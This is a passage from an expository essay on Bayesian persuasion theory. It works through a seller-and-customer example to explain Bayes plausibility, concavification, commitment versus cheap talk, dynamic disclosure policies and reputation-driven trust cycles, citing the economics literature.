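# How long-lived senders persuade short-lived receivers by controlling information

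## What a sender can make a rational receiver believe in one period

The theory of persuasion is the part of game theory that studies how one party can influence another's choices by controlling what the other knows. In its basic model, a *sender* has or controls information about some fact, the *state*, and decides what a *receiver* learns about it. The receiver then takes an action whose payoff depends on the state, and the sender cares which action it is. The sender and receiver could be a prosecutor and a judge, or a seller and a customer. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) distinguishes persuasion, which changes only what a person believes, from incentives such as payment and coercion, which change what the person stands to gain from an act.

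Many senders outlast their receivers. An online shop, for example, may deal with a hundred thousand customers, most of them only once. A receiver is *short-lived*, or myopic, if it maximises only its *stage payoff*, the payoff of the current period. A sender is *patient* if its discount factor, the weight it puts on the next period relative to this one, is close to one. A long-lived customer might buy a doubtful item today because the seller promises better ones next year or threatens to stop serving her. Neither would influence a short-lived customer, since she doesn't take future payoffs into account. *Persuasion for the Long Run* (Best and Quigley, 2017) observes that the sender can therefore influence such a receiver only through her beliefs about the state. For a single period, there is already a precise answer to how much a sender can achieve this way.

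### The seller and the customer

In Best and Quigley's example, a customer can buy an item at a price of 2. A good item is worth 3 to her and a bad one is worth 1, so she gains 1 or loses 1 by buying. The seller gets 1 from any sale, whatever the quality, and neither gets anything if she does not buy. Both know that one item in three is good, and this shared starting probability is the *prior*. Only the seller learns whether the item is good.

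The customer believes the item is good with probability μ. Buying gives her μ − (1 − μ) = 2μ − 1 on average, so she buys if μ is at least 1/2, her *action threshold*. At the prior of 1/3, buying would lose her 1/3 on average, so she does not buy. To make a sale, the seller must raise her belief to at least 1/2 using only messages.

A *signal structure* is a rule that gives the probability of each message in each state. An honest seller uses the rule "recommend good items, warn against bad ones". A seller that recommends everything uses a different rule, and its recommendation carries no information. The customer combines the prior with the signal structure by Bayes' rule, and the result is her *posterior*, her probability for the state after the message. If π(s|ω) is the probability of message s in state ω, and μ₀ is the prior, her posterior after s is

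μₛ(ω) = π(s|ω) μ₀(ω) / Σ π(s|ω′) μ₀(ω′),

where the sum runs over all the states ω′. Suppose the seller recommends every good item and a fraction x of the bad ones. After a recommendation her posterior is then 1/(1 + 2x). It equals 1 if the seller never recommends a bad item, and it falls to 1/3, where she started, if the seller recommends them all. At x = 1/2 it is exactly 1/2.

### Which beliefs the sender can produce

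One constraint binds every sender who faces a receiver of this kind. Averaged over the messages, with each message weighted by how often it occurs, the posteriors must equal the prior:

Σ τ(μₛ) μₛ = μ₀,

where τ(μₛ) is the probability that the receiver ends up at posterior μₛ. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this *Bayes plausibility*. It follows from the law of total probability, and the intuition is familiar: a customer who expected the seller's message to leave her more optimistic on average should be more optimistic already. So the seller cannot choose messages that all raise her opinion of the item. If some of them take her above 1/3, others must take her below it.

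Bayes plausibility is also the *only* constraint, which I think is the more surprising half. Pick any finite set of posteriors, with weights that make them average to the prior, and some signal structure produces exactly those posteriors with those weights. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the recipe:

π(s|ω) = μₛ(ω) τ(μₛ) / μ₀(ω).

Two checks show that this works. In each state, the message probabilities add up to one, because Bayes plausibility makes the numerators add up to the denominator, μ₀(ω). And when the receiver applies Bayes' rule to these probabilities, the prior cancels and her posterior is μₛ.

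Suppose the seller wants the customer's belief that the item is good to be 0 with probability 1/3 and 1/2 with probability 2/3. These beliefs average to 1/3, so the recipe applies. The seller sends the "buy" message for a good item with probability (1/2 × 2/3)/(1/3) = 1, and for a bad item with probability (1/2 × 2/3)/(2/3) = 1/2. The seller could also produce posteriors of 1/4 and 1/2 by sending the message that leads to 1/4 for half of the good items and three quarters of the bad ones, but it would then sell only a third of the time.

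Game theorists call this result the splitting lemma, since the sender splits one prior into several posteriors. It is older than the economics of persuasion. Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, traces it to reports that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler wrote between 1966 and 1968 at the initiative of the US disarmament agency. A main theme of those reports was that American forces would reveal what they knew by acting on it. Aumann and Maschler's problem was harder than the seller's, though the arithmetic of belief is the same. Their informed player already knows the state, cannot commit to a random rule, and faces an opponent over endless rounds, where its early moves serve as signals. *Markov games with frequent actions and incomplete information* (2013) treats the lemma as a measure of how far an informed player can "manipulate" an uninformed player's belief by a public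 announcement.

### Finding the sender's best policy

Since the sender can have any posteriors that average to the prior, it can forget about messages and choose among posteriors directly. Let v(μ) be the sender's payoff when the receiver holds belief μ and does what is best for herself. (If she is indifferent, the usual convention has her do what the sender prefers.) The sender's problem is then to

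maximise Σ τ(μ) v(μ), subject to Σ τ(μ) μ = μ₀.

The solution can be shown on a graph with the customer's belief, from 0 to 1, on the horizontal axis and the seller's payoff on the vertical axis. The payoff v is 0 until the belief reaches 1/2, and 1 from there on. A policy with two messages picks two points on this graph, and its average payoff is the height of the straight line between them, measured at the prior. The seller wants that line to be as high as possible at the prior of 1/3.

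A string stretched tightly over the top of the whole graph traces the smallest concave function that is nowhere below v. This function is called cav v, and constructing it is called *concavification*. Its value at the prior, cav v(μ₀), is the most that any policy can give the sender. In the seller's case, the string rises in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1/2, 1) and then runs flat, so cav v(μ) is 2μ up to the threshold and 1 beyond it. At the prior of 1/3, it equals 2/3. The sloped part of the string touches the graph at beliefs 0 and 1/2, so the seller should produce these two posteriors by recommending every good item and half of the bad ones.

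A sale can happen at most two thirds of the time, because every sale needs a posterior of at least 1/2. If such posteriors occurred more often, the average posterior would exceed the prior of 1/3, which it must equal.

An honest seller, by comparison, moves the customer's belief that the item is good to 0 or 1. The line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) has height 1/3 at the prior, so an honest seller makes a sale with probability 1/3 and sells only the good items. A customer who is certain that an item is good buys no more than one who is just willing to buy, so the best policy also sells bad items, as often as it can while keeping the customer willing.

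Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that two features of this policy hold much more widely. First, a receiver who takes the sender's least favourite action is certain that it is the right one. If a customer who refused still thought the item might be good, the seller could have moved some good items over to the "buy" message and sold more. Second, a receiver who does what the sender wants is typically only just willing to. If a customer were more willing than that, the seller could have recommended a few more bad items. They give the example of a car salesman who tells some buyers that a certain car is not for them, which makes him credible enough that the remaining buyers are just willing to buy.

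This result depends little on how the customer breaks ties when she is indifferent. If the seller recommends 49% of its bad items instead of 50%, the customer's posterior after a recommendation is a little above 1/2, so she strictly prefers to buy, and the seller still makes a sale about 66% of the time.

Not every sender wants this mixture of truth and falsehood. If v is concave everywhere, the string lies on the graph and the sender gains nothing by revealing information. If v is strictly convex, full disclosure is best. Kamenica and Gentzkow work out a case with a lobbyist whose preferred policy is a weighted average of the socially best policy and the lobbyist's own fixed target. The lobbyist does best by funding a fully revealing study if the socially best policy has more than half the weight, and by funding no study if it has less than half.

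### What commitment buys

The seller's 2/3 depends on the strong assumption that it can commit to its policy. When the item is bad, the policy requires the seller to warn the customer off half of the time, and each warning loses a sale. A seller that could reconsider at that moment would recommend the item instead. With *commitment*, the sender binds itself to a signal structure before it learns the state, and the receiver sees which structure it has chosen. The resulting payoff, cav v at the prior, is the *commitment payoff*.

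Kamenica and Gentzkow list settings where this assumption roughly holds. Medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before they enrol patients. A school can fix a coarse grading policy in advance. A software company can offer a limited trial version, so that the customer observes the signal herself. In their best-known example, a prosecutor chooses which investigation to run and must report the result in full to a judge, who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prior probability of guilt is 0.3, but the prosecutor's best investigation leads to conviction 60% of the time, even though the judge knows the prosecutor designed it to maximise convictions. The assumption is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the outcomes stay the same if the sender can withhold results, so long as the receiver knows which test the sender ran and can verify whatever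 the sender reports.

*Cheap talk* is the opposite case, in which the sender can send any message without penalty and cannot commit to a rule for choosing messages. In the one-period example, the seller then sells nothing. To see why, suppose that some message gave a positive chance of a sale. The seller would send only the messages with the highest chance, whether the item was good or bad. Each of those messages would have to leave the customer's belief that the item is good at 1/2 or above, which is impossible because the posteriors average to 1/3. This leaves only *babbling*, in which the seller says whatever it likes and the customer ignores it.

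Cheap talk can still help a sender who cares only about the action and not about the state. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) gives the example of a think tank advising a lawmaker on two reforms, exactly one of which is good, with equal odds. The lawmaker adopts a reform only if at least 3/4 sure it is good, and otherwise keeps the status quo. The think tank gets 2 from the second reform, 1 from the first, and 0 from the status quo. If the lawmaker trusted it to name the good reform, it would always want to name the second. Suppose instead that it recommends the second reform whenever that reform is good and also a third of the time when it is not. This recommendation leaves the lawmaker exactly 3/4 sure, and therefore indifferent, and the lawmaker adopts the reform half of the time. Either recommendation then gives the think tank an expected payoff of 1, so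 it has no reason to misreport. It would get 0 by staying silent and could get 5/3 with commitment.

A committed sender may join any two points on the graph of v, but a cheap-talk sender of this type may join only points at the same height, because otherwise it would always send the message with the higher payoff. In Lipnowski and Ravid's terms, the quasiconcave envelope of v replaces the concave one. The seller's graph has no two points of equal height that lie above the floor on opposite sides of the prior, so cheap talk achieves nothing for the seller.

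Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, prove that with finitely many states and actions, and leaving aside knife-edge preferences, commitment is valuable to a sender exactly when the committed sender strictly prefers to randomise. To see one direction, suppose the best committed policy always sends the same message in the same state. Each message must then lead to the action the sender likes best in that state, among the actions its messages produce. If another message did better, the sender could gain by sending it instead with a small probability, which would leave the receiver's response unchanged. The sender therefore never wants to switch messages and has no use for commitment. With two actions, commitment is worthless for at least a quarter of all possible combinations of preferences, so gaining from commitment, as the seller does, is common but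 far from universal.

Committing to honesty still helps the seller, raising sales from 0 to 1/3. The freedom to randomise raises them further, to 2/3. This second gain is harder to achieve when credibility has to come from repeated cheap talk, because later customers can check the seller's past behaviour against a fixed rule far more easily than against a promise to randomise.

### What the receiver gets

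If six customers are each offered one item, and two of the items are good and four are bad, an honest seller makes two sales and both buyers gain 1. Under the seller's best committed policy, four customers buy. Two gain 1 and two lose 1, so the average gain to customers is zero.

| Policy | Chance of a sale | Customer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| One-period cheap talk, or silence | 0 | 0 |
| Committed honesty | 1/3 | 1/3 |
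| Best committed policy | 2/3 | 0 |

The seller's payoff equals the chance of a sale, so the seller's and customer's payoffs add up to 2/3 under both committed policies. Selling a bad item only transfers a payoff of 1 from the customer to the seller. Switching from honesty to the seller's best policy therefore creates no value, and the seller captures all the value the information had for the customer.

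It cannot take more than that. With the right prior and knowledge of the signal structure, a Bayesian receiver never does worse in expected stage payoff than she would with no information. The proof is short. Let a₀ be the action she would take at the prior. After any message she can still take a₀, so her best action at the posterior gives her at least as much as a₀ gives at that posterior. Now average over messages. The expected payoff of a fixed action is linear in her belief, and her beliefs average to the prior, so the payoffs of a₀ average to exactly what a₀ gives at the prior. In symbols, if W(μ) is her payoff from acting as well as she can at belief μ, and u(a₀, μ) is her expected payoff from a₀ at that belief,

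Σ τ(μₛ) W(μₛ) ≥ Σ τ(μₛ) u(a₀, μₛ) = u(a₀, μ₀) = W(μ₀).

*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) credits L. J. Savage and I. J. Good with showing that free information never has negative expected value for someone who updates in this way. The paper extends the result to uncertain evidence.

The inequality means that W is convex, and *Making Information More Valuable* (2022) relates how much an agent values information to how convex this function is. The customer's W is zero up to 1/2 and then rises with slope 2, so she gains from a message only if it can move her belief above 1/2. The seller's best policy moves her belief to either 0 or 1/2, where W is zero, so the information is worth nothing to her even though it changes what she does.

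This guarantee holds only on average, before the message arrives. Half of the customers who buy under the best committed policy regret it. The guarantee is also relative to a seller who says nothing, and the customer is worse off by 1/3 than with an honest seller. Kamenica and Gentzkow still conclude from it that if persuasion systematically harms receivers in the real world, limited rationality may be at work.

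The proof needs all of the following.

- The receiver's prior is correct. One item in three really is good.
- She knows the signal structure that the sender is actually using.
- She updates by Bayes' rule.
- She takes the action that is best for her at her posterior, and the message neither costs her anything nor removes or alters the actions she already had.
- The accounting covers one receiver and one period.

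It matters a lot that the customer knows the signal structure. If she believes the seller is honest when it in fact recommends everything, she buys every time and loses 1/3 on average. The assumption that she follows Bayes' rule is also hard to relax. According to *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023), an agent who always prefers more information, and who can always profit from strictly more of it in some decision, must be a Bayesian. The restriction to one receiver and one period is easy to overlook because it matters even when the customer makes no mistake. Her purchase may still worsen the choice that the next customer faces.

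## When to disclose: a committed sender and a changing state

With one customer, the committed seller makes a sale two thirds of the time. Now suppose that customers arrive one after another, and each sees everything the seller told the earlier ones. If the quality of each item is an independent draw, a new customer learns nothing about her own item from old messages, so the seller can repeat its one-period policy with every customer. But if the state persists, so that this week's batch tends to resemble last week's, next week's customer also learns from a message that wins a sale this week. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2014), in *Optimal Dynamic Information Provision*, describe the resulting trade-off, in which disclosure may raise the sender's payoff today but reduces the sender's information advantage later.

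In the models in this literature, the state follows a *Markov chain*, a random process in which the chances for the next state depend only on the current one. Suppose the seller's quality stays the same from one period to the next with probability 1/2 and is otherwise redrawn, with a 1/3 chance of being good. In the long run one batch in three is good, and the first customer's prior is also 1/3. When the seller says nothing, customers' belief that quality is good moves half of the remaining distance to 1/3 each period.

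Telling the first customer the truth lowers the seller's best chance of selling to the second. It moves the first customer's belief to 1 or 0, so after the drift the second customer starts from 2/3 or 1/6. At 2/3 she buys without further persuasion, while at 1/6 the seller can make a sale with probability at most 1/3. These cases have probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, so the chance of a sale to the second customer is at most 5/9. If the seller had told the first customer nothing, the maximum would have been 2/3.

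### The sender's problem over beliefs

Each period runs in the same order. A receiver arrives with the belief that past messages have left behind, the sender sends a message, the receiver acts, and then the state may change. Ely (2017), in *Beeps*, reduces the sender's whole future to one equation:

V = cav[(1 − δ)u + δ(V∘f)].

The symbols have the following meanings.

- V(μ) is the most the sender can get, as a discounted average over all periods, when the current receiver arrives with belief μ.
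- u(μ) is the sender's stage payoff when the receiver acts on belief μ. It is the same function as v in the one-period problem.
- δ is the discount factor. The weight 1 − δ on the current period scales the total so that a payoff of 1 in every period is worth exactly 1.
- f(μ) is the belief with which the next receiver starts if this one ends at μ. For the seller, f(μ) = 1/3 + (μ − 1/3)/2.
- V∘f means that f comes first and V second, so (V∘f)(μ) = V(f(μ)).
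- cav is concavification, the string stretched over the graph.

The expression in brackets is the value of leaving the receiver at a particular belief, which is today's payoff plus the value of the belief the next receiver will inherit. Concavifying this expression gives the best way to split the current belief before the receiver acts. When δ = 0, the future has no weight and the equation reduces to cav u, the one-period answer.

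The equation has V on both sides, but Ely's online appendix (2016) proves that it has exactly one solution, which repeated substitution will find. Starting from any guess for V, each round computes the right-hand side and uses the result as the next guess. Raising a guess everywhere by a constant c raises the result by only δc, and a higher guess never gives a lower result, so each round multiplies the error by at most δ.

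Renault and colleagues show that, because the solution is concave, a sender loses nothing by staying silent when the receiver has two actions and is already willing to act. Disclosure can't improve today's payoff, and the sender can wait until next period to reveal anything that would help later. The one-period rule also carries over, so the sender stays silent in every period if u is concave and discloses everything in every period if u is convex.

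### The worker and the email

In Ely's main example, a principal wants a worker to keep working, but the worker stops to check his email once his belief that an email is waiting exceeds a threshold p*. Emails arrive at random at an average rate of λ per hour, and only the principal sees them arrive. The worker starts out certain that the inbox is empty. He is myopic, so a series of workers on very short shifts, each reading the log of past signals, would behave the same way. This section assumes an average of one email an hour and a threshold of 1/2.

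With no signal at all, the worker has only the clock. The chance that no email has come within t hours is e^(−λt), so his belief at time t is 1 − e^(−λt). It reaches the threshold when e^(−λt) = 1 − p*, which happens at

t* = −log(1 − p*)/λ.

For these numbers t* is log 2, or 0.69 hours. The worker stops after about 42 minutes.

If the computer instead beeps as soon as an email arrives, the worker carries on until the beep, which comes after 60 minutes on average. This is better for the principal but wasteful, because the worker is certain that the inbox is empty while the computer is silent, and he would keep working with far less certainty.

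One way to use the slack is to let each email trigger a beep only with probability z. Silence is then weaker evidence of an empty inbox, and the worker's belief that an email is waiting gradually rises until he stops even without a beep. Ely calculates the expected working time as [1 − (1 − p*)^(z/(1−z))]/(λz). This approaches 42 minutes as z falls to zero and 60 minutes as z rises to one, with a peak of about 70 minutes when z is about 0.8.

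A beep delayed by exactly t* after the first email arrives does much better. For the first 42 minutes the worker learns nothing, and his belief climbs to 1/2. After that, silence means that no email had arrived as of 42 minutes ago. The probability that one has arrived since is 1 − e^(−λt*), which equals p*, so his belief stays at the threshold and he keeps working until the beep. His belief then jumps to 1 and he stops. On average he works 60 minutes until the first email and 42 minutes more, 102 in total. A longer delay would fail because his belief would pass the threshold before any beep could sound.

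No policy gives the principal more at any moment than the delayed beep. Let w be the probability that the worker is working at time t. Whenever he works, he believes the inbox is empty with probability at least 1 − p*. So w(1 − p*) can't exceed e^(−λt), the probability that the inbox is empty. With a threshold of 1/2 and one email an hour, w is at most 2e^(−t), which falls below 1 after 42 minutes. Under the delayed beep, he works for certain until that time, t*, and afterwards with probability e^(−(t−t*)), which equals 2e^(−t). The policy keeps w as high as possible at every moment, so it is optimal whether the principal is patient or not.

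The equation for V leads to the same policy. We can start by guessing that V is the value of the immediate beep, which is a straight line falling to zero at belief 1. Since beliefs drift upwards, V∘f is a flatter line. Adding u, which is 1 up to p* and 0 beyond it, creates a drop at p*. To the left of p*, the string over this graph lies on the graph, so the principal should say nothing. To the right, the string runs straight from p* to 1, so the principal should split the belief between those two points. The new function has a kink at p*, so it differs from the guess, and the immediate beep cannot be optimal. Further rounds refine the values to the left of p* but don't change the policy.

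The worker gains nothing from the delayed beep. If his stakes are the same as the customer's, then at each moment checking rather than working is worth 1 to him if an email is waiting and −1 if none is. If the computer never beeped, after two hours he would believe that an email is waiting with probability 0.86, and checking would be worth 0.73 on average. With the delayed beep, the computer has beeped by then with probability 0.73, which makes checking worth 1, and otherwise his belief is 1/2 and checking is worth nothing on average. He gets 0.73 either way, compared with 0.86 from an immediate beep, and the delayed beep and no beep are equally good for him at every other moment too. The delayed beep saves him from checking an empty inbox but makes him 42 minutes late for the first email, and the two effects cancel.

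If an email can also cease to matter, for example because a colleague deals with it, the state can switch back. When the long-run chance that an email is waiting is no higher than p*, the principal can stop sending messages once the worker's belief is at p*, and the worker will then work forever. When that chance is higher than p*, the best policy still moves the worker's belief between p* and 1, but with different messages. While the worker is certain that an email is waiting, the principal sends an all-clear as soon as it ceases to matter. The principal also sends some false all-clears, just often enough that any all-clear brings the worker's belief to p*.

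All of this relies on the principal's commitment. The beep will end the work when the 42 minutes are up, so a principal who could reconsider would switch it off.

### The greedy policy

The delayed beep maximises the chance of work at each moment and reveals no more than that requires. Renault and colleagues call such a policy *greedy*. In their model, an advisor earns a fixed fee each time an investor invests, and the investor does so whenever the expected return is not negative. The greedy advisor says nothing if the investor is already willing to invest. Otherwise, the advisor splits the investor's belief to maximise the chance that he invests. The advisor needs to know only the investor's current belief to follow this policy, not its own discount factor or how the state moves.

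With two states and two actions, the greedy policy is optimal from every starting belief and for every discount factor. The seller's case shows why the trade-off disappears. The greedy seller uses its one-period policy on the first customer, so after the drift the second customer's belief starts at 5/12 with probability 2/3 and at 1/6 otherwise. From 5/12, the seller can make a sale with probability 5/6 by recommending all good items and five sevenths of the bad ones. From 1/6, it can make a sale with probability 1/3 by recommending all good items and a fifth of the bad ones. The average is 2/3, the same as if the seller had told the first customer nothing. The best chance of a sale is 2μ for beliefs up to the threshold of 1/2, and because this is linear, spreading beliefs within that range does not change the average. The truthful seller lost sales because it pushed some beliefs past 1/2,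 where a higher belief no longer raises the chance of a sale.

That argument applies when the long-run belief is below the threshold. If it is above, a customer who has become willing to buy stays willing while the seller is silent (as long as the state tends to persist, as it does here). So the seller only has to bring a pessimistic customer to the threshold, and the greedy policy does this as quickly as possible.

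With three states, the greedy policy can fail badly. Renault and colleagues construct a counterexample in which the state is good, mediocre or terrible. In an illustrative version with numbers, the investor needs only a 1% chance of the good state to invest if he has ruled out the terrible state, but a 50% chance if he has ruled out the mediocre one. In each period, a good or terrible state has a 1/2 chance of becoming mediocre, and a mediocre state is permanent. The investor initially believes there is a 2% chance that the state is good and a 98% chance that it is terrible.

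The greedy advisor pools the good state with an equal probability of the terrible one. The investor then invests with probability 4%. The other 96% of the time, he learns that the state is terrible, and because a terrible state can only turn mediocre, he never invests from then on. The advisor's discounted average is therefore at most 0.04, even if a persuaded investor keeps investing forever.

Suppose the advisor says nothing in the first period. By the second, the investor's belief is 1% good, 50% mediocre and 49% terrible. The advisor can split this belief so that, with probability just over 50%, the investor thinks the state is 1% good and 99% mediocre, and invests. With a discount factor of 0.9, that period alone contributes 0.045 to the average, more than the greedy policy could earn in total. The small chance of a good state is the advisor's only means of persuasion. In the first period,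 it can offset only an equal chance of the terrible state, but one period later it can offset a chance of the mediocre state 99 times as large.

This failure depends on an unusual starting belief. Renault and colleagues study chains like the seller's, in which the state stays the same until a shock replaces it with a draw from a fixed distribution. If the investor's first belief equals that distribution, the greedy policy is optimal with any number of states. For any other first belief, some optimal policy is greedy from some finite time onward.

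### More than two actions

The two-state result also requires the receiver to have only two actions. *Markovian persuasion with two states* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Hernández and colleagues, 2023) allows any finite number of actions. In its example, the quality of a seller's wine varies with the climate, and buyers choose how many cases to buy. Sales rise in steps as buyers become more optimistic, and each further step is worth less to the seller relative to the optimism it requires. The paper solves the problem when periods are very short.

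When the seller discloses depends on where the buyers' belief lies relative to the long-run average. Suppose the long-run chance of good wine is 1/3, and buyers take one case once their belief that the wine is good reaches 1/2 and a second once it reaches 5/6. Below 1/2, the seller splits the belief between 0 and 1/2, as it would in a one-period problem. Between 1/2 and 5/6, a seller who cared only about the present would split the belief between those two thresholds. A seller who also cares about the future stays silent from 1/2 up to some cutoff q below 5/6, letting the belief drift down toward 1/3. Above q, it splits the belief between q and 5/6.

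The drift explains the difference. Below the long-run average, belief rises by itself. Repeated splitting brings it to the next threshold sooner than silence would and earns more on the way, so the seller has no reason to look ahead. Above the average, belief falls by itself. A buyer left at exactly 1/2 immediately falls below the threshold and stops buying, whereas a buyer at 0.6 keeps buying for a while. Splitting therefore offers a chance of selling the second case but brings the first loss of sales closer. Near 5/6 that chance is large enough that the seller splits, but keeps the lower belief at q, safely above 1/2. Just above 1/2 the chance is small, and silence is better.

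In a smoother problem of Ely's, the best long-run policy also reveals less than the best one-period policy. A monopolist's payoff is concave at low beliefs and convex at high ones. The best one-period policy moves a high belief to either 0.031 or 1, while the best long-run policy moves it to either 0.058 or 1.

Careful handling of optimistic buyers is valuable mainly to a sender that is neither very impatient nor very patient. In the wine seller's problem, a belief that starts high eventually falls to 1/2, and the one-period policy then keeps it at either 0 or 1/2. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues note that for a very patient sender, whose discount rate is close to zero, any policy that brings beliefs to these two points is nearly optimal.

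### A sender who is still learning

So far the sender has known the state. *Persuading while Learning* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2024) studies a sender who learns it gradually, such as a government that wants people to take a vaccine while evidence of its effectiveness is still coming in. The state is fixed. Short-lived receivers arrive in turn, see all past announcements, and adopt the product if they think it is likely enough to be good. Once one receiver adopts, all later ones will too, even if the sender announces nothing more. The sender therefore has to decide, given what it has learned so far, whether to recommend adoption now or wait.

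In their two-period example, the product is good with probability 1/2, and receivers adopt if they think that probability is at least 0.72. The sender gets one reading per period. The first is right three times in four and the second four times in five. A greedy sender recommends adoption after every favourable first reading and about 6% of the unfavourable ones, which wins adoption 53% of the time. Without a recommendation, receivers put the probability that the product is good at 1/4, and even a favourable second reading would raise it only to 0.57, too low for them to adopt. If the sender waits for both readings before saying anything, it can win adoption 64% of the time.

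The best policy depends on how much the sender values an adoption that comes one period late. If a late adoption is worth half as much as an immediate one, the greedy policy is best. If it is worth 80% as much, the sender should persuade in the first period, but less often than it could. At 96% or more, the sender should say nothing until the second period.

Waiting helps the sender only when the second reading is of middling quality, so better information later does not always make waiting more attractive. With a middling second reading, the sender can use a strong first reading to make up for a weak second one. If the second reading is pure noise, waiting brings no useful information. If it is perfect, the sender wins adoption 69% of the time in total whether or not it is greedy at first, so it may as well start early.

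Arieli and colleagues note that a discounted version of their model is a special case of the advisor's problem, with the sender's belief as the state. The chain then has as many states as the sender has possible beliefs, which helps explain why the greedy policy can fail. They prove that if a sender who is better informed today would also be better informed tomorrow, as when readings are independent given the state, it is optimal in each period to recommend adoption when the sender's belief lies in some interval around the receivers' threshold. Of all the ways to achieve a given chance of adoption today, this one uses the least information. The sender may hold back its best news, which can support recommendations in more doubtful cases later. When the sender's belief moves up or down a fixed grid one step at a time, a sufficiently impatient sender does best by revealing everything it knows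 until someone adopts.

### A ceiling on the long-run average

Timing can thus matter a good deal to the sender, but its benefit is limited. If the state evolves independently of the receivers' actions and starts at its long-run distribution μ₀, no policy gives the sender a discounted average payoff above cav v(μ₀), the commitment payoff for a single period. Jain (2026) sets out the argument in *Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback*.

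Let μₙ be the period-n receiver's belief before the sender's message in that period. It depends on earlier messages, so it is random in advance. The proof has three steps.

1. In period n the sender faces a one-period problem with prior μₙ, so its expected stage payoff is at most cav v(μₙ).
2. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function over several beliefs is at most its value at the average belief. Hence E[cav v(μₙ)] ≤ cav v(E[μₙ]).
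3. Messages leave the average belief unchanged, by Bayes plausibility, and the drift leaves the long-run distribution unchanged. So E[μₙ] = μ₀ in every period.

Adding up the periods with their discount weights gives

(1 − δ) Σ δⁿ⁻¹ E[cav v(μₙ)] ≤ (1 − δ) Σ δⁿ⁻¹ cav v(μ₀) = cav v(μ₀).

The seller's payoff is at most 2/3, however patient the seller is and however it times its messages. The greedy policy achieves this bound because it spreads beliefs only along the straight part of cav v, where Jensen's inequality holds with equality.

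If the state's starting distribution isn't μ₀, the same argument works with μ₀ replaced by the distribution of the state in each period, a version that Renault and colleagues also use. This version gives the limit of 2e^(−t) on the chance that the worker is working. The worker's principal does well at first only because the inbox starts out empty. The argument depends more on the other assumption, that receivers' actions don't change the state. If a sale today could change what the next customer faces, the sender could influence the average belief itself, and the third step would fail.

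A committed seller could also reach the ceiling by keeping each message private. Every customer would then arrive with a belief of 1/3, and the seller could repeat its one-period policy. This works for any number of states or actions. A public history of messages cannot raise a committed sender's average above this level and may lower it.

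## Credibility from a public record of past accuracy

A public history of messages cannot help a committed seller and may hurt it, but a seller that cannot commit needs one because its customers have no other reason to believe it. Such a seller gains nothing from a single period of cheap talk. If later customers can look up what it told earlier ones and how those items turned out, though, a lie that wins a sale today may lose sales later. Best and Quigley study a sender whose only reason to be accurate is this threat, and work out how much the sender can gain.

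### How disbelief punishes a lie

In the model, each item is good with probability 1/3 regardless of what earlier items were like, so customers can't learn about a new item from old messages. They use the record only to predict how the seller will behave. Each period has four steps.

1. The seller learns whether the item is good.
2. It sends a message, which costs nothing and which no promise restricts.
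3. A new customer, who has seen every past message, purchase and review, decides whether to buy.
4. If she buys, she posts a review of the item's quality, which joins the record.

For the moment, suppose that reviews are always right, a condition that Best and Quigley call *perfect monitoring*.

Each customer buys whenever she thinks her own item is good with probability at least 1/2, so she won't refuse to buy just to punish a liar or protect later customers. A lie can therefore hurt the seller only by changing what later customers believe. It can change their beliefs because babbling is always a possible equilibrium for the rest of the game: if customers ignore the seller's messages, the seller has no reason to choose them with care, and customers are then right to ignore them. So customers can expect honesty while the record is clean and babbling after a lie, and a customer who disbelieves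 a seller with a recent lie on its record is predicting its behaviour correctly.

Customers are right to expect honesty only if the seller is patient enough. An honest seller sells to one customer in three. Recommending a bad item gains it 1 today, but if customers then ignore it forever, it loses 1/3 in every later period. With discount factor δ, those losses are worth δ/(3(1 − δ)) today, which exceeds 1 if δ is above 3/4.

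A milder threat is enough to deter a patient seller. If the next n customers ignore the seller after a lie and later customers trust it again, the lie costs it δ(1 − δⁿ)/(3(1 − δ)). At δ = 0.9, being ignored by three customers costs the seller 0.81, too little to deter a lie, but being ignored by four costs 1.03, which is enough. When reviews are accurate, an honest seller never triggers this punishment, so it earns 1/3 per period, the same as it would by committing to honesty.

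### Why lying some of the time gains nothing

With commitment, the seller could earn 2/3 by recommending all the good items and half of the bad ones. Suppose it tries the same policy with only its record to support it, and customers expect this and follow its recommendations. The seller must then recommend some bad items and warn against others, which it will do only if both choices give it the same total payoff. Recommending a bad item earns 1 today, so the lie must reduce the seller's future payoffs by exactly 1. If the loss were smaller, the seller would recommend every bad item and customers would stop listening, and if it were larger, the seller would never lie.

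In a thought experiment from an earlier version of Best and Quigley's paper, the seller tosses a coin over each bad item to decide whether to warn the buyer or lie, and by luck the coin always lands on the side for warning. This seller never sells a bad item, so it averages at most 1/3 per period. Because it was indifferent between warning and lying each time, its luck didn't lower its payoff, so the policy can't have been worth more than 1/3 per period to begin with.

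Pei (2023), in *Repeated communication with private lying costs*, gives a version of this argument that covers every equilibrium and every discount factor. At some points in the game, the customer will refuse to buy whatever the seller says, and the seller earns nothing. At all other points, some message would lead her to buy. Her beliefs must average to 1/3, so the seller's strategy must also include a message that leads her to refuse, and the seller must sometimes send it when the item is bad. Suppose the seller instead sends that message for every bad item. This doesn't lower its payoff, because it already sent the message for some bad items and so must have been indifferent. It then sells only good items, so its average payoff is at most 1/3.

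Lying still makes customers worse off. A very patient seller loses about a third of a sale on each customer who ignores it, so about three customers must ignore it after each lie to cancel the sale it gains by lying. While customers trust the seller, it lies to one in three of them, because two-thirds of its items are bad and it recommends half of those. On average, then, three customers listen and two of them buy, one getting a good item and the other a bad one, and the next three customers ignore the seller. An honest seller would also have made two sales to these six customers, but both buyers would have gained 1, whereas here one buyer's gain is canceled by the other's loss.

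Best and Quigley call this alternation a trust cycle. They tentatively suggest that voters who ignored experts before the Brexit referendum and the 2016 US election were in the low-trust phase of such a cycle, but they don't test the idea. Lying less also leaves the seller's payoff unchanged. If it recommends a quarter of its bad items instead of half, it still averages 1/3, while customers average 1/9, compared with the 1/3 they would get from an honest seller.

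### Three formulas for the sender's best payoff

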